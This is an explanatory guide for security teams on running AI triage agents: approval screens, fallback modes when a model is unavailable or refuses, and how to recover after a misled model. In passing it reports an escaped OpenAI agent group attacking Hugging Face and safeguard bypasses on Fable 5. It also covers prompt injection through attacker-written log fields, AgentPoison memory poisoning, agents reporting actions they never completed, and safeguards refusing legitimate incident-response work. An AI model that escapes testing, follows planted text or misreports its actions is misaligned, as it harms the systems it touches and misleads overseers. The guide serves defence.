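A misled agent may misdescribe an action in its approval request, so separate software should write the request. Suppose an agent proposes at 02:40 to disable the account of an administrator called Keller. The screen might show:

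| Item | What the analyst sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Disable Keller's account on all systems | The recorded command |
| Effect and reversal | Tonight's backups will stop; an analyst can restore the account in two minutes but must restart the backups | The list of services that use each account |
| Raw evidence | A sign-in from a new country at 02:31 and a new administrator account at 02:36, with links to both records | The sign-in system's log |
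| Origin of any text | The reason given for the new account is "approved migration"; whoever controlled Keller's account could have written this | A list of fields that users can fill in |
| Strongest contrary reading | Keller is travelling in that country, and maintenance is planned for tonight | The travel calendar and the change schedule |

The screen should show a contrary reading of the agent's proposal: the best innocent explanation if the agent proposes containment, or the most serious attack that fits the evidence if it proposes closing an alert. Fixed lookups can supply much of this, and a second model could add to it, though it may share the first model's errors. No published study appears to have tested whether a contrary reading helps SOC analysts.

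Links to the records matter because an explanation alone can make over-reliance worse. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task from scratch. The university SOC's Companion made checking easier by taking a screenshot of each page it consulted. Banstola and colleagues found that ease of verification seemed to most influence whether analysts adopted Companion's work. A screenshot shows what a lookup returned, but the analyst still has to judge whether it was the right lookup.

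A tool can show the model's verdict last, or not at all. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) recommend that tools show evidence by default and leave out the verdict. Their paper, *LLMs in the SOC*, covers 3,090 GPT-4 queries made over ten months by analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' security. The analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of the queries. The study didn't measure whether the analysts' decisions were correct. The model also had no access to the SOC's systems, so analysts may have had little reason to ask it for verdicts.

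The effect of displayed confidence is even less clear. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies have examined how confidence signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate.

### Deciding before seeing the model's verdict

In a stricter design, the analyst records a verdict before seeing the model's. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that this reduces over-reliance, but Singh and colleagues add that people may then reject good advice. It can also be slower. In the time-pressure experiments, participants who saw the AI's advice first were significantly faster under pressure than those who answered first.

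Bono's control group gives a rough idea of the trade-off in hiding the agent's verdict from analysts in a SOC. Analysts who couldn't see the verdict missed fewer of the wrongly cleared attacks, but they also called 35% of the correctly cleared emails malicious, compared with 14% when the verdict was visible. If the 48 closures that the invented SOC reviews each day were all harmless emails, reviewers who couldn't see the verdict would raise about 17 false alarms, and those who could would raise about seven. Showing the verdict after the analyst has answered might remove some of the extra false alarms, but Bono didn't test that.

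The delay is easiest to justify for closures, where waiting does little harm and seeing the verdict did the most harm. For an urgent containment, the analyst should see the evidence and the proposed action together.

A team can test the idea on its own analysts by planting cases in which it has changed the model's verdict from "malicious" to "harmless". Analysts see the verdict immediately in a random half of the cases and only after giving their own answer in the other half. If the difference were as large as in Bono's trial, about 40 cases in each half would give the team roughly an 80% chance of detecting it.

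## How does a team keep working when the model is unavailable or withdrawn?

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and spread through its internal systems over a weekend. The security team recovered a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions and sent it to leading commercial models for analysis, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests.

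Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused a large part of the work when Hugging Face tried to analyze a security incident, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). The analysis required submitting real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

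Hugging Face's team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on the company's own machines, so this second attempt sent no attacker data or stolen credentials outside Hugging Face. They used the model to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models that had escaped from a security test. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun containment and forensic work with open-source models when the two companies made contact.

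People could hardly have done this analysis by hand in time. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later count of about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. At one minute per action, reading them all would take 293 hours, or eight days for the invented SOC, which has 36 analyst-hours a day. At one minute per cluster, it would still take three days. Much of the material was also encoded. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered after reproducing the attacker's key.

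Part of the response needed no model. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and then began replacing others as a precaution. A team that can't work out which credentials an attacker took can replace all of them, which causes more disruption but requires less analysis.

Few SOCs could copy the rest of the response as quickly as Hugging Face, which works with open models every day and had machines that could run a large one. It advises choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

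### Why providers block defenders

Nine days before the attack began, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described the safeguards on that model. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers for potentially harmful security work and block what they detect. Anthropic set them to block some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes harmful requests less likely to get through, and an attacker who finds a small gap in the safeguards usually gets answers only to the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected it to frustrate legitimate users.

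Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that responders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code or flag their accounts in the middle of an incident. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes him and notes that his business depends on open models. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, argues that such restrictions may make everyone less safe, since attackers can use open-weight models that lack them. The incident shows how the safeguards hindered one defender, but not how many attackers they stopped. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

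Providers now place fewer restrictions on verified defenders. OpenAI wants to give access to as many legitimate defenders as possible, based on verification and accountability. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers malware analysis and incident response, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work.

It is unclear how much Blue would have helped Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the Blue version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2% of requests for advanced security work, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary version and 95% for the specialised model. Those requests were for tasks such as developing chains of exploits, and Blue might refuse far fewer requests to analyse a log of somebody else's exploits.

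Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has a tier called Defense Access for security operations, incident response and malware analysis. Customers without this access can still triage alerts, but the safeguards may interrupt their malware analysis. A SOC could therefore use a model for months without a refusal, then get its first one while analyzing malware during a serious incident.

A team should apply for Defense Access before it needs it, because Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days and the attack on Hugging Face lasted four and a half. On many products, an administrator must also turn the access on, and a company that monitors other firms' systems needs a separate approval that takes about a week. Access keys must expire within seven days, and the tier will stop accepting them on 15 December 2026, so a forgotten key could cut off the SOC's access even while the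 model is running. Approved users may still get refusals, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

A model can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to how the SOC uses it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* announced the same day that the company had to disable both models for all customers. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality.

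The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the findings were minor and that other public models could produce them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic gave no date for Fable 5's return to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

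Few SOCs probably depended on a model that had been out for only three days, but the same order a year later could have stopped a tool that analysts used on every shift. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a team that had already tested an older one could have switched to it.

The service had also changed when it returned. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the reported bypass, and warned that the classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so part of a SOC's work might now come from another model. A team should therefore repeat its known-answer tests before giving the returning service any authority.

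### What a second model can replace

A replacement helps only if the cause of the failure doesn't affect it too.

| Failure | Another model from the same supplier | A model from another supplier | An open-weight model on the team's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier withdraws one model | Usually works | Works | Works |
| The supplier has an outage or closes the account | Fails | Works | Works |
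| Safeguards refuse attack material | May refuse too | May refuse too | Depends on the model, which the team can test beforehand |
| The SOC loses its internet connection | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Planted text misleads the model | May fail too | May fail too | May fail too, often more easily |

The last row shows the main limit of switching models, because a second model that reads the same email could be misled by the same cover story. Open-weight models were also generally more vulnerable in Gray Swan's tests, so a team that switches to one to escape an attack could end up worse off. The remedy for a misled model is to restrict what it reads and does.

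Two products from different vendors may run on the same model and fail together. A team should ask each vendor which model its product uses and what the product does when that model stops responding.

The team needs to work out why a model refused, because an attacker can cause refusals, as UAC-0099 apparently tried to do with its nuclear weapon request. If the model refuses one file, the team should send that file to an analyst. Refusals across many unrelated cases suggest that the supplier has changed the model's safeguards, in which case switching to another model makes sense.

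### Four fallback modes

A team needs to decide in advance how to reduce the model's role, so that nobody has to negotiate it in the middle of the night. The table lists four fallback modes for the invented SOC. The thresholds are examples that a team would adjust based on its own records.

| Mode | Trigger | Who may order it | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Too many misses in known-answer tests, an unannounced change of model, or an action that the agent reported but never completed | Software, or any analyst on shift | Closing alerts, changing systems and saving notes for later cases | Log searches, summaries and draft queries |
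| Cleaned data only | Someone finds text planted to mislead the model | Any analyst on shift | The model's access to raw emails, files and fields that outsiders can write | Triage from labelled records and facts that software has extracted |
| Replacement model | No answers for 15 minutes, refusals in five unrelated cases within an hour, or withdrawal of the model | The shift lead, from a list of tested models | The usual model, and all automatic actions until the replacement passes its tests | The tasks on which the team has tested the replacement |
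| People and fixed rules | No tested model is available, or the team can't tell which outputs to trust | The shift lead, who informs the head of the SOC | All use of models | Detection rules, the alert queue, log searches, written playbooks and the policy engine |

Reducing the model's authority should be easy, and nobody should have to justify doing so if the concern turns out to be a false alarm. Restoring that authority should require a manager's decision and a fresh set of known-answer tests, because a service that responds again may still give wrong answers.

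Switching the agent to **advice only** must change its permissions. A misled model that is merely told to stop closing alerts can still close them, so the team should disable the credentials it uses to close alerts and change systems, and have the policy engine reject its proposals.

This mode puts a heavy load on analysts, because they must now decide on the 940 alerts that the model used to close. At one minute each, this would take almost 16 hours, and analysts would just be clicking through the model's verdicts. The team would do better to hide those verdicts and use only the evidence the model collects. If that evidence cut the time per alert from 20 minutes to 10, the analysts could handle 216 alerts a day. The rest would have to wait, as they do when the team works without a model.

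The **cleaned data only** mode requires software set up in advance to identify the fields an outsider can write to and replace them with labels, as AIOpsShield does for telemetry. The model can still count failed logins or compare sign-in times, but people have to read the reported emails and suspicious files. At first, the team should combine this mode with advice only, since it may not yet know which other records contain planted text. The agent should still have no access to its stored notes, which may also contain it.

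A replacement model should start with less authority than the model it replaces. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse a log, where a wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. Before letting a replacement close alerts, a team must test it separately on the team's own cases, using the exact version it will run. Hugging Face ran a quantised version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory and can give different answers from the original.

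**People and fixed rules** is the only mode that a problem with AI can't disable, as long as the rest of the SOC doesn't depend on the model.

### The parts that must run without it

If alerts reach a SOC's analysts only after the model has processed them, a model outage stops the alerts and looks like a quiet period. In a better design, each alert goes straight into the queue and the model works on a copy. If no verdict arrives within ten minutes, software marks the alert as unprocessed and shows it to the analysts. A counter that compares the number of incoming alerts with the number of verdicts can then reveal the outage.

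Detection rules, including the rule that pages a responder, have to run in ordinary software. Hugging Face used language models to separate real signals from noise, and credits them with bringing the attack to light. However, noze reports that several security tools had raised signals during the attack, and nothing combined them or assigned them the right severity. The busiest day was a Saturday, with 7,677 attacker actions. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. A fixed rule can do that without a model.

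Analysts also need direct access to the raw logs. If they normally search by asking the model questions, they should have saved queries for common cases and an account that works without the agent. The SOC should keep the original records alongside the model's summaries, since a summary may leave out details that nobody knew would matter when the model wrote it. It should also keep playbooks, telephone numbers and the list of protected machines where analysts can open them during an outage.

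### Which 108 alerts to read

Without the model, the invented SOC's 36 analyst-hours cover 108 of the day's 1,000 alerts, or about 11%.

When an outage lasts a few hours, the main harm is delay. If alerts arrive evenly, 167 arrive during a four-hour outage and the analysts read 18. The model can work through the other 149 when it returns. In a suspension as long as Fable 5's, 19,000 alerts would arrive and the team would read 2,052, leaving nearly 17,000 unread. It therefore matters a great deal which alerts the analysts choose to read.

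The team can first reduce its workload by using software to group alerts that come from the same rule and the same computer within an hour. In Hugging Face's log, 17,600 actions formed 6,280 clusters, or 2.8 actions per cluster. Those were an attacker's actions rather than a day's alerts, but at the same ratio 1,000 alerts would form 357 groups. A group takes longer to read than a single alert, and at 25 minutes per group the team can read 86 groups, or 24%.

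Alert grouping must not rely on text that an outsider can write, because an attacker could then make a real attack look like another copy of a harmless event. Analysts should also look at any alert that differs from the rest of its group.

Next, software ranks the groups by severity, which the detection rule sets, and by asset value, which is the importance of the affected computer or account. The table shows one possible day, with invented chances of an attack. A real team would estimate these from past cases.

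| Type of alert | Alerts | Groups | Chance that a group is an attack | Groups read | Expected attacks left unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High severity, important system | 40 | 20 | 5% | 20 | 0 |
| High severity, ordinary system | 110 | 40 | 2% | 40 | 0 |
| Lower severity, important system | 250 | 90 | 0.5% | 18 | 0.36 |
| Lower severity, ordinary system | 600 | 207 | 0.1% | 8 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 357 | | 86 | 0.56 |

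With this ranking, the analysts leave an average of 0.56 attacks a day unread. If they chose 86 groups at random, they would leave about 1.9 a day unread. The calculation assumes that they recognise every attack they read.

The analysts should choose the eight groups from the last row at random. Under these assumptions, they would find slightly more attacks by reading eight more groups from the row above instead, but they would never discover if the assumptions were wrong. Another reason to sample the last row is that an attacker who knows the ranking can try to stay there.

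Extra staff make the most difference in the third row. Reading the other 72 groups in that row would take 30 hours, or six hours each for five more analysts, and would reduce the unread attacks to about 0.20 a day. The extra staff could be former analysts now in other departments or people from an outside monitoring service. Both need accounts and some training before the outage. Overtime can fill the gap for a day or two, but is unlikely to fill it for 19 days.

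Fixed rules can take over some of the work in the lowest row. For example, software could close an alert about a large night-time transfer if the backup server sent it to the usual destination at the scheduled time. The team should write and test such rules in quiet periods, because rules written under pressure tend to be too broad.

The team accepts a risk by leaving the remaining groups unread, and a named manager should approve it in writing. For this day, the team might record that 271 groups are unread, that it expects them to contain an attack about every other day, and that the manager will review the decision each morning. At that rate, a 19-day suspension would leave about 11 attacks unread. The team would find some of them through other alerts, because an attack often raises more than one.

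Unread alerts must stay marked as unread. If someone closes them to empty the queue, anyone who checks the records later may think a person judged them harmless. The team also has to keep the logs long enough to review them when the model returns.

While the backlog lasts, the SOC can also reduce the risk by letting the policy engine isolate laptops on weaker evidence than usual, requiring administrators to sign in again, or postponing system changes that normally cause many false alarms. Each measure inconveniences somebody outside the SOC, so the manager who accepts the risk should have the authority to impose them.

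### What official guidance covers

US government guidance supports this kind of preparation in general terms. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations have contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party AI systems, and that they assign responsibility for overriding or switching off an AI system that doesn't perform as intended. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010) recommends that organisations work out how long they can tolerate the loss of each system, prepare an alternative and exercise the plan.

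The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with other agencies in 2023. The guidelines advise developers to be ready to switch to an alternative for critical systems if a supplier's component doesn't meet their security criteria. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), also by CISA, the NCSC and partner agencies, covers AI that helps run industrial equipment. It calls for human oversight and ways for the AI to fail without disrupting critical operations, and warns that operators may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails.

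A SOC team has to use its own figures to decide how many test cases a triage model may miss before it loses its authority, who on a night shift may switch it off, and what share of alerts the team may leave unread. None of these documents sets those limits. They also don't cover a model that keeps running but refuses to examine attack material, which was Hugging Face's problem.

### Rehearsing without the model

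A team can measure how well it copes with losing the model by rehearsing an outage. In the simplest rehearsal, the team blocks the connection to the model for an hour and records how long the software takes to detect the outage, whether any alerts disappear, and how soon the first unread alert reaches an analyst. A planned hour in a quiet period is enough to reveal whether the queue, the search tool or the login system depends on the model in a way the team didn't know about.

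A longer exercise tests the analysts by having them work a full shift without seeing the model's output. The model keeps running in the background, and software stores its verdicts. The team plants some known attacks and measures how many the analysts find and how long they spend on each alert. Every alert still gets read during the exercise, and afterwards the team can compare the analysts' decisions with the model's on the same SOC cases, a comparison missing from published research.

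The figure of 108 alerts a day assumes that analysts spend 20 minutes on each. If they are out of practice and need 30 minutes, the same team can read only 72 a day, a third fewer.

That loss of skill is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured it in a SOC. The university analyst who relied on the Companion may still have been able to do the work by hand. Even so, regular practice takes little extra effort and would help guard against it. In the invented SOC, six analysts already re-examine 48 closed alerts a day, or eight each. These reviews double as practice if the analysts gather the evidence themselves and don't see the model's verdict. New analysts could handle their first few hundred alerts by hand to learn the skill.

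The incident plan should name the replacement model, as noze recommends, and the team should rehearse using it on the kind of material that causes refusals. Running it on an old attack log with real commands and malicious code will show whether the model analyses the log, how fast it runs on the available machines, and whether anyone on the night shift knows how to start it.

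## What must be redone after the model has misled the team?

A fallback mode lets the team keep handling new alerts, but it does not correct the model's earlier mistakes. Somebody still has to reopen the alerts the model wrongly closed, unblock the addresses it wrongly blocked, and correct its false statements in the tickets, where the next analyst can still read them. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026), drawing on earlier research, notes that clearing an agent's message history does not undo the changes the agent has made in other systems.

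An incident at Cline, which makes an AI coding agent, shows how harm can continue after a flaw is fixed. In December 2025 Cline began using a model to triage problem reports submitted to its code repository. According to the security company Snyk, an attacker could exploit this set-up to steal the tokens Cline uses to publish its software. A researcher reported the flaw on 1 January and published it on 9 February, and Cline then fixed it within 30 minutes. Cline said it had replaced its credentials, and replaced them again after a report that some might still work, but it failed to revoke one token properly.

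*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that on 17 February somebody used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which remained the current version for about eight hours. The altered version only installed a separate, legitimate program, but somebody could have used the same token to publish malware.

### Stop the agent and keep the evidence

A SOC can work through the recovery in this order:

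1. Revoke the agent's credentials and end its sessions, then try the old credentials to confirm that they fail.
2. Block its outgoing connections and disable its tools.
3. Copy its prompts, inputs, tool calls, outputs and stored notes, record the model version, and stop the automatic deletion of old logs.
4. Find the earliest decision that the failure could have affected.
5. Reopen the alerts that the model may have closed wrongly since then.
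6. Reverse the agent's harmful actions.
7. Correct false statements in tickets, stored notes and reference documents.

The first two steps follow guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute. In Help Net Security's summary, the team acts on four layers at once: it revokes credentials and suspends sessions, blocks outgoing traffic, disables tools and freezes the agent's state, and restricts data while increasing logging. These measures work even before the team knows what went wrong. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which analyses a hypothetical hidden compromise, recommends similar measures for that reason and warns that replacing the model may not end the incident.

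Published advice differs on whether to contain the agent or copy the evidence first. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry project, calls for forensic copies before containment. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man puts stopping the harm first and adds that containment should be reversible. A SOC can mostly follow both. Revoking a credential destroys little evidence, so it can come first. For systems with memory, the Coalition's containment measures include clearing the agent's memory. That could destroy the note that misled the model, so the team should copy the memory first.

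Stopping an agent abruptly can also do damage. Saul (2025), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, writes that customers often improvise containment, and that killing an agent can corrupt the systems that depend on it. He leads the AWS team that helps customers during security incidents, but he cites no specific cases. A SOC team might stop an agent after it has isolated only one of two infected computers. Someone then has to compare the actions the policy engine approved with the state of each system.

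### Find the earliest affected decision

The first wrong verdict the team notices is rarely the first one the model gave. To find the cause, the team can list every record, document and stored note the model read before giving that verdict, and trace the error to the text or missing data behind it. The team then looks for every other decision that used the same material. If the cause is a stored note, that search starts from the day the agent saved it, which may be weeks before the verdict that exposed it.

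Ordinary agent logs may not contain enough detail to trace how the model was misled. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a research assistant that gave a user false information. From its log, the analyst could rule out a hallucination and a manipulated web page, so the remaining explanation was a poisoned document in the knowledge base. But the log didn't record individual function calls, so the analyst couldn't tell which one had brought the document in. The source code contained 1,895 calls that might have done so. The log excluded only 377 of them, and checking the other 1,518 by hand would have taken hours.

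Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that links each part of an application to the type of source it reads, such as memory or web pages. In eight attack incidents on five applications, an analyst using Origin found every entry point and had 64% to 94% less to inspect. If the application logged the input to the call at the entry point, the team can identify the exact file to remove. Origin covers only applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, which excludes agents that choose their own searches, as many SOC agents do.

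### Which of 9,400 closed alerts to reopen

Suppose an analyst in the hypothetical SOC finds a real attack among the closed alerts. The model had closed the alert because of a false explanation the attacker wrote in a log field. The team now has reason to doubt the model's last ten days of work, which at 940 closures a day is 9,400 alerts. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 3,133 analyst-hours, or 87 days for a team that has 36 analyst-hours a day and does nothing else.

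The team can use what it knows about the cause to narrow the search. The table is based on the assumptions that one in five closed alerts contains attacker-controlled text, that the error began when the supplier changed the model four days ago, and that a quarter of the remaining alerts are of the same type as the missed attack.

| Alerts to reopen | Number | Analyst-hours |
|---|---|---|
| All closures in ten days | 9,400 | 3,133 |
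| Only those with attacker-controlled text | 1,880 | 627 |
| Of these, only those closed by the new model version | 752 | 251 |
| Of these, only alerts of the same type | 188 | 63 |

The first filter alone saves about 2,500 hours. It would save about half that if three in five alerts contained such text, which is possible in a SOC that mostly handles emails and web requests.

Each filter depends on a theory about the failure, and if the theory is wrong, alerts about real attacks stay closed. For instance, the false explanation might also have misled the old model version. The team should therefore review a random sample of the alerts it has excluded. Reviewing 300 takes 100 hours. If analysts recognise every error and find none in that sample, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the excluded closures are wrong. One percent of 9,212 alerts is still 92, so a clean sample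 supports the theory but doesn't show that every closure was correct.

Searching for the attacker's exact words is the easiest first step, but it misses reworded versions. The filters also have to match the cause of the model's error. If the model went wrong because a tool cut off its search results, attacker-controlled text is irrelevant, and the team should look for closures that relied on a search that reached the result limit.

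The model may already have been failing when it last passed a test, so the date of that test is a weak boundary for deciding what to redo. If the team plants 20 attacks a day and sets an alarm at two misses, a model that misses 10% of attacks still passes on 39% of days. It would pass three days in a row only about 6% of the time, so it is safer to redo work from the last run of three passed days. This works only if the tests included the kind of text or missing data that caused the failure.

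Software can reduce the work further by checking all 9,400 alerts against the team's fixed conditions for closing an alert and listing those that never met them. Analysts should start with important systems and with alerts whose logs will soon expire. Reviewing old alerts takes time from new ones, so the reopened alerts should join the same queue, ranked by how likely each is to be an attack.

Published procedures give little help with reopening past decisions. In its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), OWASP asks teams to assess the effects on business workflows and users, but its recovery steps for attacks on AI systems mainly concern the model, its data and the surrounding infrastructure. The Coalition for Secure AI's recovery steps cover restoring the service, monitoring it, informing users and keeping the business running. Neither list includes reopening past decisions, and no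 SOC appears to have published an account of doing so after its model failed.

### Reverse actions and correct the records

The list of actions to consider reversing should come from the policy engine's log, because the agent may have reported actions that it never completed. An analyst then checks whether independent evidence supports each action. A misled model may still have correctly quarantined hundreds of phishing emails, and releasing them all would create a new problem. The team can't retrieve data that has left the company, but it can replace any passwords and tokens in that data and may have to notify the people affected.

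Analysts should mark the model's statement as withdrawn in tickets and add the corrected finding, with a link to the evidence. Deleting the statement would hide why colleagues acted as they did. People outside the SOC who received a report based on the statement, such as a customer or a regulator, need the correction too.

Stored notes need more care because software may load them without anyone asking. AWS's agent memory service, for example, automatically retrieves stored content and adds it to later conversations. The Coalition for Secure AI's procedure for poisoned memory is to suspend access to the affected part, send a copy to analysts, compare the suspect entries with earlier harmless ones, and then delete or relabel them. If the attack has affected how the agent plans its work, the team also resets the agent. A SOC that keeps dated copies of its notes can restore the last copy made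 before the earliest affected decision, and analysts can then add back later notes they have checked.

The same false statement may have reached playbooks, lists of trusted senders or the case history that other agents consult. Many agents search such documents through an index, which is a separate, searchable copy of the text. If the team corrects a document but not the index, these agents will still find the false statement.

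Ordinary tests may not reveal that the team has missed a poisoned entry. In AgentPoison, a research attack that the Coalition describes, agents retrieved the poisoned records at least 82% of the time when a request contained the attacker's trigger words, while accuracy on other requests fell by no more than 1%. After the clean-up, the team therefore has to test the system again with the attacker's own text.

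AgentPoison is one of five case studies in the Coalition's framework. Four are research demonstrations, and the fifth is the 2019 theft of customer data from Capital One, where the attacker exploited a misconfigured web firewall. The framework therefore gives no real incident as an example for its advice on cleaning an agent's memory.

### Records that must already exist

Saul warns that evidence nobody collected before an incident does not exist. A team can't recreate it by running the old alert again, since a model may give a different answer to the same input. For each decision, the SOC needs these records:

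| Record | What the team can do with it |
|---|---|
| The full input, including the system prompt (the application's standing instructions) | Search for the text that misled the model |
| The raw output and the time | Find the earliest wrong verdict and the statements that people copied from it |
| The model's name and version | Separate decisions made before and after a change |
| Each tool call and its result, including errors and cut-off searches | Find closures based on missing data |
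| The stored notes and documents that the model retrieved | Trace a false statement to other cases |
| The policy engine's decisions and the commands it passed on | List the actions to check and reverse |
| A case number that links all of these to the alert and the ticket | Reopen the right alerts |

The SOC also needs to keep dated copies of the stored notes, the results of its known-answer tests, and the original security logs for as long as it might want to reopen an alert. The agent must not be able to change these records. Guidance from AWS and SANS calls for storing prompts, tool calls and responses where nobody can alter them, and for keeping backups that the agent's credentials don't give access to.

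Privacy is likely to be a bigger obstacle to keeping the full inputs than storage space, because they include employees' emails and may contain passwords. At an assumed 200 kilobytes per alert, 1,000 alerts a day would take up 18 gigabytes in 90 days. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends keeping enough evidence to reconstruct events without retaining unnecessary sensitive data. A team can restrict who may open the full inputs and delete them after a fixed period, but it then can't reopen older decisions in the same way.

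### Conditions for return to service

The first condition for restoring the agent's authority to close alerts or change systems is that the team has found the cause of the error. In ordinary software the cause is usually a faulty line of code, but Microsoft points out that a model's error doesn't come from one. A SOC only needs to identify the text or missing data that led to the error and the control that should have limited the harm. If the team can't find either, the agent should remain without that authority.

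The team then adds the failed case to its known-answer tests, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also recommends. One clean run is weak evidence that the fault is gone. In Nakajima's trials with a fixed output format, one model hid the malicious task in 12% of runs, so a single repeat would have missed the fault 88% of the time. The team would need 24 clean runs to bring the chance of missing such a fault below 5%. It should also test reworded versions of the case, since the attacker can write them too.

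Next, the model runs without authority on live alerts while software stores its verdicts where analysts can't see them. Over ten days, the invented SOC can plant 200 attacks. If the model misses four of them, its true miss rate is probably below about 5%. During those ten days, the SOC would be relying on people and fixed rules alone and would leave five or six attacks unread, so a tested replacement model is valuable.

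The team then restores the model's authority in stages. The Coalition recommends a phased return with closer monitoring and management approval at key points. *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends restoring network and messaging access only after the team has replaced credentials, checked the policies and run tests. The stages below are an example for the invented SOC.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for the next stage |
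|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give verdicts that analysts don't see | 24 clean runs of the failed case, and no more than four misses in 200 planted attacks |
| 2 | Run searches and draft reports, with new credentials | One week in which software finds no invented evidence |
| 3 | Close low-severity alerts of one type | Two weeks in which analysts re-examine a fifth of these closures and find no missed attack |
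| 4 | Close other types of alert, then take reversible containment steps | A manager approves each addition |

If a condition is not met, the agent goes back one stage. If the original failure recurs, the team revokes the agent's credentials again and reopens every alert the agent has closed since stage 3 began.
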